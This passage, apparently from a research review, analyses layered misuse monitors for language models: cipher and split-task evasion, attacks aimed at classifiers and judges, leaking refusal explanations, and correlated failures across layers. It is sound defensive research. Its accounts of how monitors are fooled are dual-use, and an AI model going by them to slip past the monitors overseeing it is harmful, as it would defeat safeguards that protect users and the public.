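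A probe could instead use the generator's own decoding. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an open 70-billion-parameter model to understand particular ciphers, then trained one probe across the copies. The probe caught 97% to 100% of harmful messages, including 99.5% of those in a type of cipher absent from its training data.

That is the best result for any monitor on ciphers, but the test included no harmless messages in cipher, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the cipher rather than the harm. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training helped enormously, which could happen whether the probe learned to detect ciphers or harm. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the probe.

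Probes can also miss a harmful request in a long prompt. When Kramár and colleagues placed such requests in or beside huge amounts of harmless code, a simple probe that averaged its score over every token missed 99% of them. Probes that scored text by its most suspicious short stretch missed only 2% to 3%, even though they weren't trained on long prompts. But one variant that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Each harmful request in these tests was in one piece, and if an attacker split a request up and scattered the parts, there might be no single stretch that stands out.

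### Harm spread over several exchanges

Mosaic prompts have a counterpart in tasks for AI agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, each split into about six harmless-looking steps. The researchers aimed to keep any single step from containing both a dangerous capability and the details that make it harmful. They checked the steps with three monitors that could see neither the full task nor the neighboring steps.

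A monitor has a better chance of recognizing a harmful task if it can read the full history. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 simulated conversations in which a user split up a harmful task. With thresholds that flagged up to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

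The 78% is surprisingly high for a monitor with no history. In many of the conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful on the way to the final goal, so a more careful attacker would probably do better. The 10% allowance is also generous. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of its traffic, although ordinary traffic is easier to judge than harmless conversations designed to resemble harmful ones.

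Flagging an attack at the right time is harder. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the task was complete. The best monitor did this in only about half of the harmful conversations, and nearly all the other flags came too early. An early flag still stops the attack, but it suggests that the monitor was reacting to the subject before any harm had occurred. In a separate test, where the agent refused at the first harmful step, most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations.

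More history can even mislead a monitor that is asked to judge the wrong thing. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the overall intent of the tasks, and it did no better than chance when the harmful instruction came from a document or tool. It separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when it was given the same history but asked about the agent's latest action.

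Probes can follow a conversation too. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports probes that track how activations change between turns. On six open models, they classified conversations with more than 80% accuracy after three turns and reached over 90% at best. Half of the test conversations were harmless, so even 90% accuracy could mean wrongly flagging one in ten harmless ones. All of these monitors read one conversation at a time, so they could still miss a task that a user split across several.

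### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing studies vary one thing at a time, usually with small generators and attackers who don't adapt. A decisive experiment would test each of several generators, from weak to very strong, with monitors that use 1%, 10% and 100% as much computation as the generator. Testers would disguise harmful and harmless questions in the same ways, so that a monitor couldn't do well just by detecting that a question was in code. They would set every monitor to the same low rate of false refusals, perhaps 0.1%.

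Each monitor would judge the answer alone, then the whole exchange, then the exchange with a decoded version of the answer, and finally the exchange with a correct statement of what the answer means. If an error disappears when the monitor gets the request, the monitor lacked context. If it disappears only with the decoded version or the plain statement, the monitor failed to decode the answer. If the monitor is wrong even then, disguise was not the problem. A probe would run alongside, and a separate set of tasks split across several exchanges would test monitors with and without the earlier exchanges.

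Attackers would get equal time to adapt to each setup. For every disguise that got through, the testers would measure how much accuracy the generator lost on hard, harmless questions. If the disguises that beat a 1% monitor still reduced the generator's accuracy by a third, even with the strongest generators, small separate classifiers would be a worthwhile defense against disguise. If that loss fell toward zero while more disguises got through, operators would have to run much larger monitors or depend on the generator's refusals. And if a probe kept working where the small monitors failed, operators could use the generator's ability to decode a message without trusting its decision about whether to answer.

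## Is the monitor the easier target?

A monitor that has all the information it needs can still give the wrong verdict. Attacks on the monitor exploit these errors, and Zhu and colleagues found that such attacks can leave the generator's accuracy almost intact. Whether attackers should usually target the monitor depends on how hard its errors are to find.

### Why a monitor might be easier to fool

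Operators run a monitor on every exchange, so they usually keep it small. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that spotting misuse is a capability, and that more powerful models could catch subtler problems. For example, Leong (2026) reports in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that an automated attack got a classifier with 86 million parameters to pass 47 of 100 harmful prompts, most of which large commercial models still rated as harmful. But capability doesn't guarantee robustness. Davies reports that capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

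To fool a monitor, the attacker also only has to push one number below a threshold, and can see whether each attempt worked. Exploiting a generator is harder because the generator has to keep producing accurate, detailed content for the whole answer. If a monitor judges an exchange only once, a single error lets everything through. A classifier that rescores the answer at every token is harder to beat in this respect, because the attacker has to keep it wrong until the harmful part has reached the user.

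### Why it might be harder

Developers train generators to be both helpful and safe, and many attacks exploit conflicts between the two aims. A classifier has only one task, so it offers fewer openings for persuasion. Leong had a language model rewrite each of 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times, using the small classifier's score as feedback, and only one prompt got past the classifier. Yeo and colleagues' rewriting attack, with up to 45 attempts per request, beat generators with no added defense on at least 88% of requests. If the success rate per attempt were constant, 20 attempts would have beaten them on at least about 61%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and measures of success.

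The user also can't hold a conversation with a monitor. It sends no replies that an attacker could question or gradually steer.

Finally, a developer can replace a monitor, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their separate input and output classifiers. An attack fitted to the old monitor's errors may then fail against the new one. Leong took 50 attacks that had fooled the small classifier and tried them on Llama Guard 3, a larger open classifier. None worked, which puts the true transfer rate below about 7%.

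### Tests of existing monitors

Wang and colleagues ran nine jailbreak attacks against Llama 3 8B, first alone and then with each of 13 monitor configurations. They recorded how often an attack beat the whole system and how often it got past the monitor.

On average, 23.7% of attacks succeeded against the generator alone. Nine of the configurations judged the request rather than the answer, and they let through between 26.9% and 95.8% of attacks. By this measure, all nine were easier to get past than the generator.

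The measure favors the generator, however. An attack on the generator succeeded only if a judge gave the answer the maximum score for harm, so even a confused or feeble answer counted as a successful defense. A monitor got credit only for flagging the request. Llama 3 gave maximally harmful answers to just 4.4% of requests in Bengali, which may be due as much to weak Bengali as to safety training. The attacks also worked much more often on Vicuna 13B, an older generator, so the ranking of the two layers depends on which generator an operator uses.

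Adding a monitor still helped in most cases. The best configuration, a classifier that reasons before giving its verdict, cut the average success rate to 13.5%. It also used the most memory and caused some of the longest delays.

Many monitors are themselves language models, which can mistakenly follow instructions in the text they are supposed to judge. Wang and colleagues tested this with 203 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model processes. The monitors kept assessing the text for threats instead of following the injected instructions, but their ability to catch the injections was "modest at best".

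That result is reassuring only about complete takeover. An attacker needs just one wrong verdict, which a monitor can return without abandoning its task. Also, the samples came from a general public collection, not from people trying to fool these particular monitors.

Attackers who target the monitors can do much better. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2026) reports that a pipeline that let through 0% of ordinary attacks let through 71% of attacks that targeted its layers in turn.

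### Giving the attacker less to learn from

According to *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, an article about the same study, the 71% figure assumes attackers know which component blocked each request. Some current systems reveal this, but operators could withhold it. The article also notes that the tests allowed the classifiers to flag 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real product could tolerate. This gave the tested pipeline an advantage that most operators' pipelines would lack.

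Hiding which component refused a request may only slow an attacker down. For instance, if a system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, the change in its answers may reveal the block. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, cite work by other researchers who could tell from outside a deployed system whether the monitor or the generator had refused.

An operator can also hide the monitor's score so that attackers can't use it to see how close an attempt came. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, lists obscuring confidence among the controls in its guide *Input threats*.

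The wording of a refusal can leak information too. *FORK* (Man, Shang et al., 2026) studies AI agents whose monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. In its example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, and an attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. If the monitor rejects the payment with a fixed message, the agent gives up and the rent stays wrong. If the monitor explains that a new recipient must appear in two records, the attacker learns what to fake. A safer message would say that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient, which lets the agent correct the payment without giving the attacker anything to exploit.

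The researchers measured this trade-off with an attacker that read every message and adapted. A scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any of five attempts worked.

| Monitor's message | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, untrained monitor | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, trained monitor | 31.1% | 68.4% |

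The untrained monitor had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks, but its explanations still helped the attacker far more than the user. On another benchmark, where the attacker never saw the monitor's messages, explanations raised attack success by only 1.5 percentage points.

Training changed the monitor's decisions as well as its messages, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately. In a further test with a different model as the monitor, Man and colleagues kept the trained decisions and changed only the messages. Replacing the fixed refusal with trained explanations raised the share of legitimate tasks completed from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%. Operators can therefore explain refusals without leaking information, but they need to test the explanations on an attacker who reads them.

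### Limiting and linking attempts

Limiting attempts is an easy way to protect a monitor, because repeated tries make a success more likely. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, a user limited to five tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 50 tries, so the operator also has to recognize when several accounts belong to one campaign.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack defeated deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process. It concludes that defenders must also watch for patterns across many queries.

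Several flags on one user can be strong evidence even when each flag alone is weak evidence. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and the errors are independent. A user who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more. In practice the errors are not independent, because a chemistry teacher, for example, may trigger the same monitor every week. An operator who relied on the count alone would suspend some of these users, so repeated flags are a better reason to review an account than to ban it automatically.

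OWASP recommends controls for both problems, including rate limits, checks for suspicious series of inputs, and logs that connect requests to a user or session. It adds that privacy law may restrict what an operator can record.

### Retraining without reopening old holes

Wang and colleagues count the ability to retrain as an advantage of classifiers, although they note that training takes a lot of data and computation. A developer also has to decide which attacks to train on, because training only on the latest one can bring back weaknesses that earlier training had fixed.

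Man and colleagues avoided this by saving every version of their attacker and monitor as the two improved against each other. They measured how often each attacker beat each monitor, then chose training opponents mainly from the mix of attackers that did best against the monitors' strongest response. The success rate on new scenarios was 31.1% with this method and 36.2% when they trained the monitor only against the newest attacker. They ran each training method only once, so chance may explain part of the gap.

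Their method revised a library of written rules without changing the model's weights. It needed only 65 pairs of tasks, each pairing a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same setting, and the finished rules also worked when other models served as the monitor. A developer could update this kind of monitor even faster than one that needs new weights.

### Noticing that a classifier is under attack

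A developer can retrain only on attacks that someone has noticed. Successful attacks are hard to notice by watching the classifier's scores for a sudden change, because they produce scores that look harmless. When Leong fed 22 successful attacks into a stream of ordinary prompts, an alarm based on the classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

In a study published in June 2026 and since corrected, Leong tested an alternative in which a second model scores the same text and disagreement between the two models triggers an alarm. An attack tailored to one classifier's errors will often leave the second model's classification unchanged.

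The main test used 49 attacked prompts that the small classifier rated as safe. Leong first compared its score on each prompt with the score from another local classifier, raising an alarm when the gap was larger than on 95% of unattacked inputs. Comparison with Llama Guard 3 exposed 37 of the attacks (75.5%), and comparison with a classifier of the same architecture as the target exposed 46 (93.9%). Together, the two comparisons caught 48. Random text of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm on only 12.2% of prompts, so the alarm was not just a reaction to gibberish.

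Large commercial models can also act as the second model. Leong asked each model for a risk score and counted an alarm when the model rated a prompt harmful but the small classifier had passed it. Detection ranged from 49% to 96% across 19 models. Most of these models gave harmful requests about the same average score with or without the attack text, so they were probably detecting the request rather than the attack, and the method in effect adds a more capable monitor.

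GPT-4o mini, one of the cheapest models, cost about three cents per thousand checks, caught 41 of the 49 attacks and wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. That false-positive rate is 14 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged for refusal, so an operator would do better to check flagged prompts further than to refuse them.

The method gives no signal when the two models agree. In a separate test where both rated nearly all the content as harmful, it raised an alarm on only 1 of 50 prompts. That is harmless if the first classifier blocks them anyway, but the method also gives no signal when both models rate a harmful prompt as safe. When the attacker had full access to two closely related classifiers, 11 of 20 prompts got past both. One classifier had rated some of those as safe even before the attack, but of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged, 6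 got past both. GPT-4o mini's detection rate was also lower in Spanish (63%) than in English (84%).

A badly configured monitor may not work at all. Some models reason privately before answering, and that reasoning counts toward the limit on output length. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Software that treated an empty reply as "safe" would have let every attack through.

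Leong recommends choosing a second model that the attacker has not optimized against, measuring how often the two models disagree on ordinary traffic, and alerting on sustained disagreement. The evidence supports using this method to flag attackers who target one classifier and ignore the other. That evidence comes from one type of automated attack on one small classifier, so the detection rates may not carry over to the larger classifiers around commercial models.

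### Measuring which target is cheaper

Attackers spend time and queries and lose accounts, but few studies measure these separately for each layer. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Those times are for whole systems, so they don't show which layer caused the delay. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Closed systems often have monitors that downloaded models lack, but their generators also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the monitors' effect either.

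Testers can start by counting how many refusals come from each layer. Zhang, Guan and colleagues point out that this takes no extra work, because a monitor's block replaces the generator's reply, so each refusal comes from only one layer. They placed WildGuard, an open classifier, in front of two open generators and sent encoded harmful requests. The monitor produced 41% to 45% of the refusals, and the generators produced the rest. When the researchers gave the monitor the original request in plain text, which no real operator would have, its share rose to 99%. A test that gives the monitor the plain text will therefore greatly overstate how hard the monitor is to beat.

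These counts show which layer refused, but not how hard that layer is to get past. To measure that, testers would give equally skilled attackers the same time and number of queries against a generator with its monitors off, and against the monitors around a generator that never refuses. They would hold false refusals equal across the two setups and record how much effort it took to find the first attack that worked on most requests.

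To compare the two layers, testers would have to attack each one, repair it, and attack it again. Suppose attackers need 5 hours to beat the monitor and 20 to beat the generator, but the developer can repair the monitor in a day and the generator in a week. If every repair forces attackers to start again, keeping an attack working for four weeks takes 140 hours against the monitor and 80 against the generator, even though the monitor is easier to beat once.

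Outside researchers can't yet run this comparison on the most capable products without the companies' help, because they lack access to the companies' monitoring systems, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* notes.

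## Do the layers fail together?

An attacker who can easily beat one layer still fails unless the other layers miss the same harmful input. This shared miss is called a co-failure, and it corresponds to the holes lining up in the Swiss cheese model.

### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of harmful inputs and another misses a share p₂. The share that both miss is:

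P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If the misses are unrelated, φ is 0 and the rate at which both layers miss is the product of their individual miss rates. The correlation is positive when the layers tend to miss the same inputs, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

Even a small correlation between two layers' misses can greatly increase the joint miss rate when both layers are good. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would jointly miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were unrelated, but about 11 in 10,000 if φ were 0.1. If each layer missed half of all attacks, the same correlation would raise the joint miss rate only from 25% to 27.5%.

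φ is harder to interpret when one layer is much better than the other, because it can reach 1 only if both have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 3% of attacks and the other misses 72%, φ can't exceed about 0.11, even when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one does. A low φ between two such layers is no evidence that they have different weaknesses.

### Why separately built systems share failures

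Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Engineers expected this to be very reliable because they assumed separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

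Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and each ran on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 125 tests. They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

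The students were told not to discuss the project, and the shared mistakes appeared at both universities. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a line, and more than one programmer covered only one of the two angles at which this happens. The mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37 of those same tests. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. They also caution that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others.

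A mathematical model by Eckhardt and Lee shows that uneven difficulty is enough to cause co-failures. Suppose two monitors guard the secret of Maya's party. On nine questions in ten, such as a direct question about the party, each monitor has a 5% chance of missing the danger. On the tenth, perhaps a question about Friday's bakery order, each has a 60% chance. Each monitor then misses 10.5% of the questions overall, so multiplying the rates predicts that both miss 1.1%. The real figure is higher:

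0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.8%

That corresponds to a φ of 0.29, even though on any given question a mistake by one monitor doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In general, when the same inputs are hard for both layers, their joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs.

If different inputs are hard for different layers, the correlation can be much lower, and even negative. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this reasoning to computer security and argues that each layer should be strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. Keeping development teams apart does not guarantee independent failures, because the finished programs still receive the same inputs, and that alone can make their failures correlate.

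Diverse versions were still much more reliable on average than single ones, so an added layer is worth including, but engineers should expect less from it because of co-failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that engineers have to assess how dependent the failures are.

### AI judges and fixed rules

An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so operators often have monitors check each action before the agent takes it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether such monitors miss the same harmful actions, using 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One of the five monitors was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns. The other four were judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and return a verdict. Three were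 from Anthropic and one was from OpenAI.

The table compares two of the pairs. The φ values follow from the formula above.

| Pair | Miss rates | Joint misses if unrelated | Actual joint misses | φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Rule layer and judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the number of unrelated layers, each with the pair's typical miss rate, that would produce the same joint rate:

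n = ln P(both miss) / ln √(p₁p₂)

For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would have. For the rule layer and the judge, it is about 2.1, but they shared only seven misses, too few to distinguish that from 2.

Every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, while every pair that combined the rule layer with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the harmful actions, and it scored 1.3 to 1.4 when paired with each of the others. When Yang switched to an earlier version of Claude Sonnet, that judge missed 21 harmful actions instead of 95, but every pair of judges still scored lower than every pair that included the rule layer.

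The figures above count it as a catch when a judge is uncertain and answers "review", which passes the action to a person. The OpenAI judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a human reviewer stopped all 47, and 9.8% if there was no reviewer and they went ahead.

Yang also counted what an extra layer adds to a stack of three judges. For each of the four ways to choose three judges out of four, Yang counted the missed actions that a further layer would catch. With "review" counted as a miss, the rule layer caught 86 across the four stacks and the remaining judge caught 22. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the layer caught no more of the actions these stacks had missed. A developer who looked only at the rule layer's accuracy could wrongly conclude that the change had made the stack safer.

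Low correlation between the layers' errors isn't enough if a layer misses too much. In one part of the test, covering subjects such as cloud accounts and software deployment, the rule layer missed 53% of the harmful actions, so even with unrelated errors it would have let through about half of what a judge missed. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues explain in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of a combination depends both on how effective each technique is and on how their failures are related.

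Yang also did not establish that the rule layer's errors are independent of the judges'. The pairs that included the rules failed a statistical test for independence, mostly because the estimates were too imprecise to fall within the limits Yang had set in advance. Yang then tried 558 risky command-line scripts collected by another team. All the monitors missed most of them, and the pairs that included the rules fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

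The most important limit is that no attacker adapted to any of these monitors. Someone who knows the rule layer's patterns can write harmful actions that match none of them. The rule layer misses all such actions, so the joint miss rate on them equals the judge's, no matter how low φ was on ordinary actions.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker. In a study from August 2026, revised in November, they put seven safeguards around two older open generators, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for Vicuna, which refuses less readily.

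Two of the safeguards are filters for odd text. One measures how improbable the wording is, and the other looks for anomalous tokens. Two more are probes, one placed early in the generator's processing and the other midway. The guard model is an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier that checks both the prompt and the answer. A reminder added to the prompt encourages the generator to refuse. The last safeguard, a perturbation defense, makes several altered copies of the prompt, has the generator respond to each, and returns a response of the more common type, refusal or compliance.

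The table shows how often each safeguard blocked prompts from three sets, all based on the same 100 harmful goals. The reminder and the perturbation defense don't appear because they change what the generator does instead of blocking anything.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with a fixed suffix | Individually optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
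| Anomalous-token filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Midway probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter for improbable text stopped every suffix attack, which adds strange-looking text, but was useless against fluent prompts. The midway probe, which scored 0.93 on ordinary prompts, caught most plain requests but none of the optimized ones. The early probe separated two collections of harmless text better (0.87) than it separated harmful text from harmless (0.64), so it was partly detecting the text's subject or source.

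Alotaibi and Ahmed then asked whether an attack achieves the same harmful goals against different safeguards, whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attack gets past the full stack of safeguards. Using a measurement for one of these questions to answer another can give the wrong result.

### Which goals the attack reaches

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of the 100 goals succeeded, to see whether the same goals were reachable against each one. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, those figures would suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

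However, the attack's successes also correlate across runs when there is no safeguard. The attack involves chance, so Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against Vicuna alone, and the goals reached by any two runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.03 above that baseline, and the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.09. Most of these safeguards barely affected the attack, so attacking two of them was much like attacking an unprotected generator twice.

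Some goals were also much easier to reach than others, and the choice of goal explained 69% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how hard each goal was to reach without safeguards, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the same adjustment reduced the correlation by only 34%, so how much difficulty matters depends on the generator.

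The guard model's correlations (φ) with the other safeguards were far lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but they aren't evidence that it fails on different goals. The attack succeeded on 3% of goals against the guard model and 72% against the improbable-text filter, and the largest possible φ for those rates is about 0.11. The measured φ for this pair was also 0.11, so the attack succeeded against the filter on nearly every goal where it succeeded against the guard model.

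### Which prompts two safeguards both miss

Every layer in a working stack faces the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their attacks and tried all of them on every safeguard. The improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, not because of the usual reason, that two safeguards have the same weaknesses. Both also had a correlation of 1 with having no safeguard at all, a comparison that most tests leave out.

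A high block rate can be just as misleading. With Llama 2 as the generator, the midway probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the results still correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected generator. Llama 2 would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. The anomalous-token filter blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcome much more often.

### Beating the assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attack adapt to the whole stack. All seven safeguards together let through 2% of attempts, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. There were too few successes to tell whether the other six helped. They then removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six.

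For 47% of the goals, the attack had beaten all six safeguards when each was tested alone, so they predicted that it would reach 47% against the full stack. It reached 57%. The strongest safeguard alone let through 65%, so the stack helped, but less than half as much as predicted. None of the four two-layer stacks they tested did better than its stronger layer alone. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

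Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another, but randomness in the attack probably explains much of it. With no safeguard, each run reached about 74% of the goals. At a correlation of 0.62, two such runs both reach a given goal only about 67% of the time. Treating them as tests of two safeguards would suggest that the pair stopped 7 points' worth of attacks, even though neither run had a safeguard. The gaps for the four two-layer stacks were similar, at 7 to 9 points. The prediction for six layers required six separate runs to succeed, so chance failures could lower it even more. Whatever the cause, the prediction made the stack look safer than it was.

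### A different attack changes the ranking

The attack that produced these results searches for wording to put around a harmful request. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with an attacker model that reads the generator's replies and rewrites its own prompts. This second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmless prompts that each setup refused.

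| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomalous-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Midway probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Perturbation defense | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Reminder | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The second attack got past the guard model about six times as often as the first, with a thirtieth of the tries. The guard model classified the framing in the first attack's prompts as a jailbreak attempt, but the second attack reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. The guard model contributed very little against the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard in place.

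The reminder, by contrast, did nothing against the first attack but cut the second attack's success rate by about two thirds. A developer who had tried only the first attack would have thrown the reminder out. Together, the guard model and the reminder come close to what Littlewood and Strigini recommend, since each is strong where the other is weak. But a developer would have to test the two together before relying on them, and the reminder caused more false refusals than any other safeguard.

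### False refusals add up too

A stack refuses a harmless request if any one of its layers does. Positive correlation between the layers' false refusals is therefore an advantage, because the stack refuses fewer harmless requests in total when those errors overlap.

Counting only the safeguards' own refusals, at least one of the seven refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. That number would have been about 81 if the refusals had been unrelated, and 39 if they had overlapped completely. By this count, users had about a quarter fewer harmless prompts refused than they would have if the layers' refusals had been unrelated.

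The assembled stack lost that advantage. It refused 83 of the 100 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the reminder and the perturbation defense, which change how the generator responds. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the probes run on activations that the other safeguards have altered. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate set.

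Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than this, because the 100 prompts were harmless counterparts of the harmful ones. The probes' thresholds also transferred badly. Alotaibi and Ahmed aimed for each safeguard to block about 1% of general instructions, but at that setting the midway probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in this test. A deep stack doesn't have to be this restrictive. Luo and Han's largest stack had six safeguards and refused only about 8% of its harmless test prompts. Developers still need to measure false refusals on the full stack, because adding up each layer's own refusals can greatly underestimate the total.

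### A probe and a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared monitors built for a much stronger generator. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers had tried to get harmful information out of the system. None of these red teamers' work had been used to train the classifiers. The researchers scored each exchange with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and with two separate classifiers of different sizes, and set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

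When the monitors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious, the probe agreed less with the larger classifier than the two classifiers agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, which takes more compute.

The probe and the classifiers learned from the same pool of examples, so different training data can't explain why they disagreed. They differed mainly in their input, since the probe read activations and the classifiers read text. Yang's rule layer and judges read the same text, but only the judges interpreted it. Both results suggest that changing how a monitor works reduces the errors it shares with other monitors more than switching to another company's model does.

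The comparison has two weaknesses. The team chose the monitors' weights using the same exchanges as the final test, which can exaggerate the benefit, although equal weights did nearly as well. The red teamers had also finished their attacks before this test, so none adapted to the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed's midway probe also looked excellent until it faced an attack tailored to it, though it was a simpler probe on a much weaker generator. Cunningham and colleagues' later red-teaming of the cascade that uses the probe let attackers adapt, but it measured the whole system, so it can't show whether the two monitors still made different errors.

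### Fitting the results together

Yang advises developers to combine monitors that work in different ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed got little protection from combining filters, probes and a reminder, even though these work in very different ways. Both can be right. Under the formula, when an attack drives one layer's miss rate to 100%, the joint miss rate equals the other layer's. Combining different layers therefore helps only if each one still catches some of the attacks an adversary would really use.

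The studies agree that some inputs are hard for every layer, but they disagree on how much of the correlation between the layers' failures this explains. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the correlation on Vicuna to difficulty. Yang's estimates for the judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on which other monitors Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang counted "review". The rest could reflect blind spots that the judges share, or differences in difficulty that the tests did not measure.

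Yang also reports that the judges' correlations match those in the original version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. That match shouldn't count as confirmation. In their revised paper, Alotaibi and Ahmed disclose that attacks on different safeguards in an earlier version could use the same random numbers, so some attacks repeated the same search. The new figures come from separate searches and no longer support the idea that particular pairs of safeguards share weaknesses.

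### What would settle it for current systems

None of these studies measures how a current generator's refusals correlate with the mistakes of the monitors around it, although the choice of which layer to strengthen depends on that correlation. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results for Jev imply a correlation of about 0.02 (φ) between the monitor's misses and the generator's willingness to answer, but nobody had tuned the prompts against either layer.

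A developer could measure whether the layers fail together by recording every layer's decision on every attack, even after another layer has blocked it. The generator would also have to answer blocked prompts privately, so that testers could see which ones would have done harm. Testers would need to repeat each attack several times, with and without the monitors. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs gave a baseline correlation of 0.50, which no pair of safeguards exceeded. A third run lowered the average baseline to 0.30, which eight pairs exceeded.

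Next, attackers would adapt to the full stack, and then to the stack with each layer removed in turn. They would have equal time for each version, and the testers would reset the thresholds to keep false refusals constant. If attacks succeeded much more often when either the generator's refusals or the classifier was removed, each layer would be stopping attacks that the other missed. If success rose only when the classifier was removed, the generator's refusals would be adding little. The test would need at least two unrelated types of attack, because a single type could produce a misleading ranking, as it did for the guard model and the reminder.

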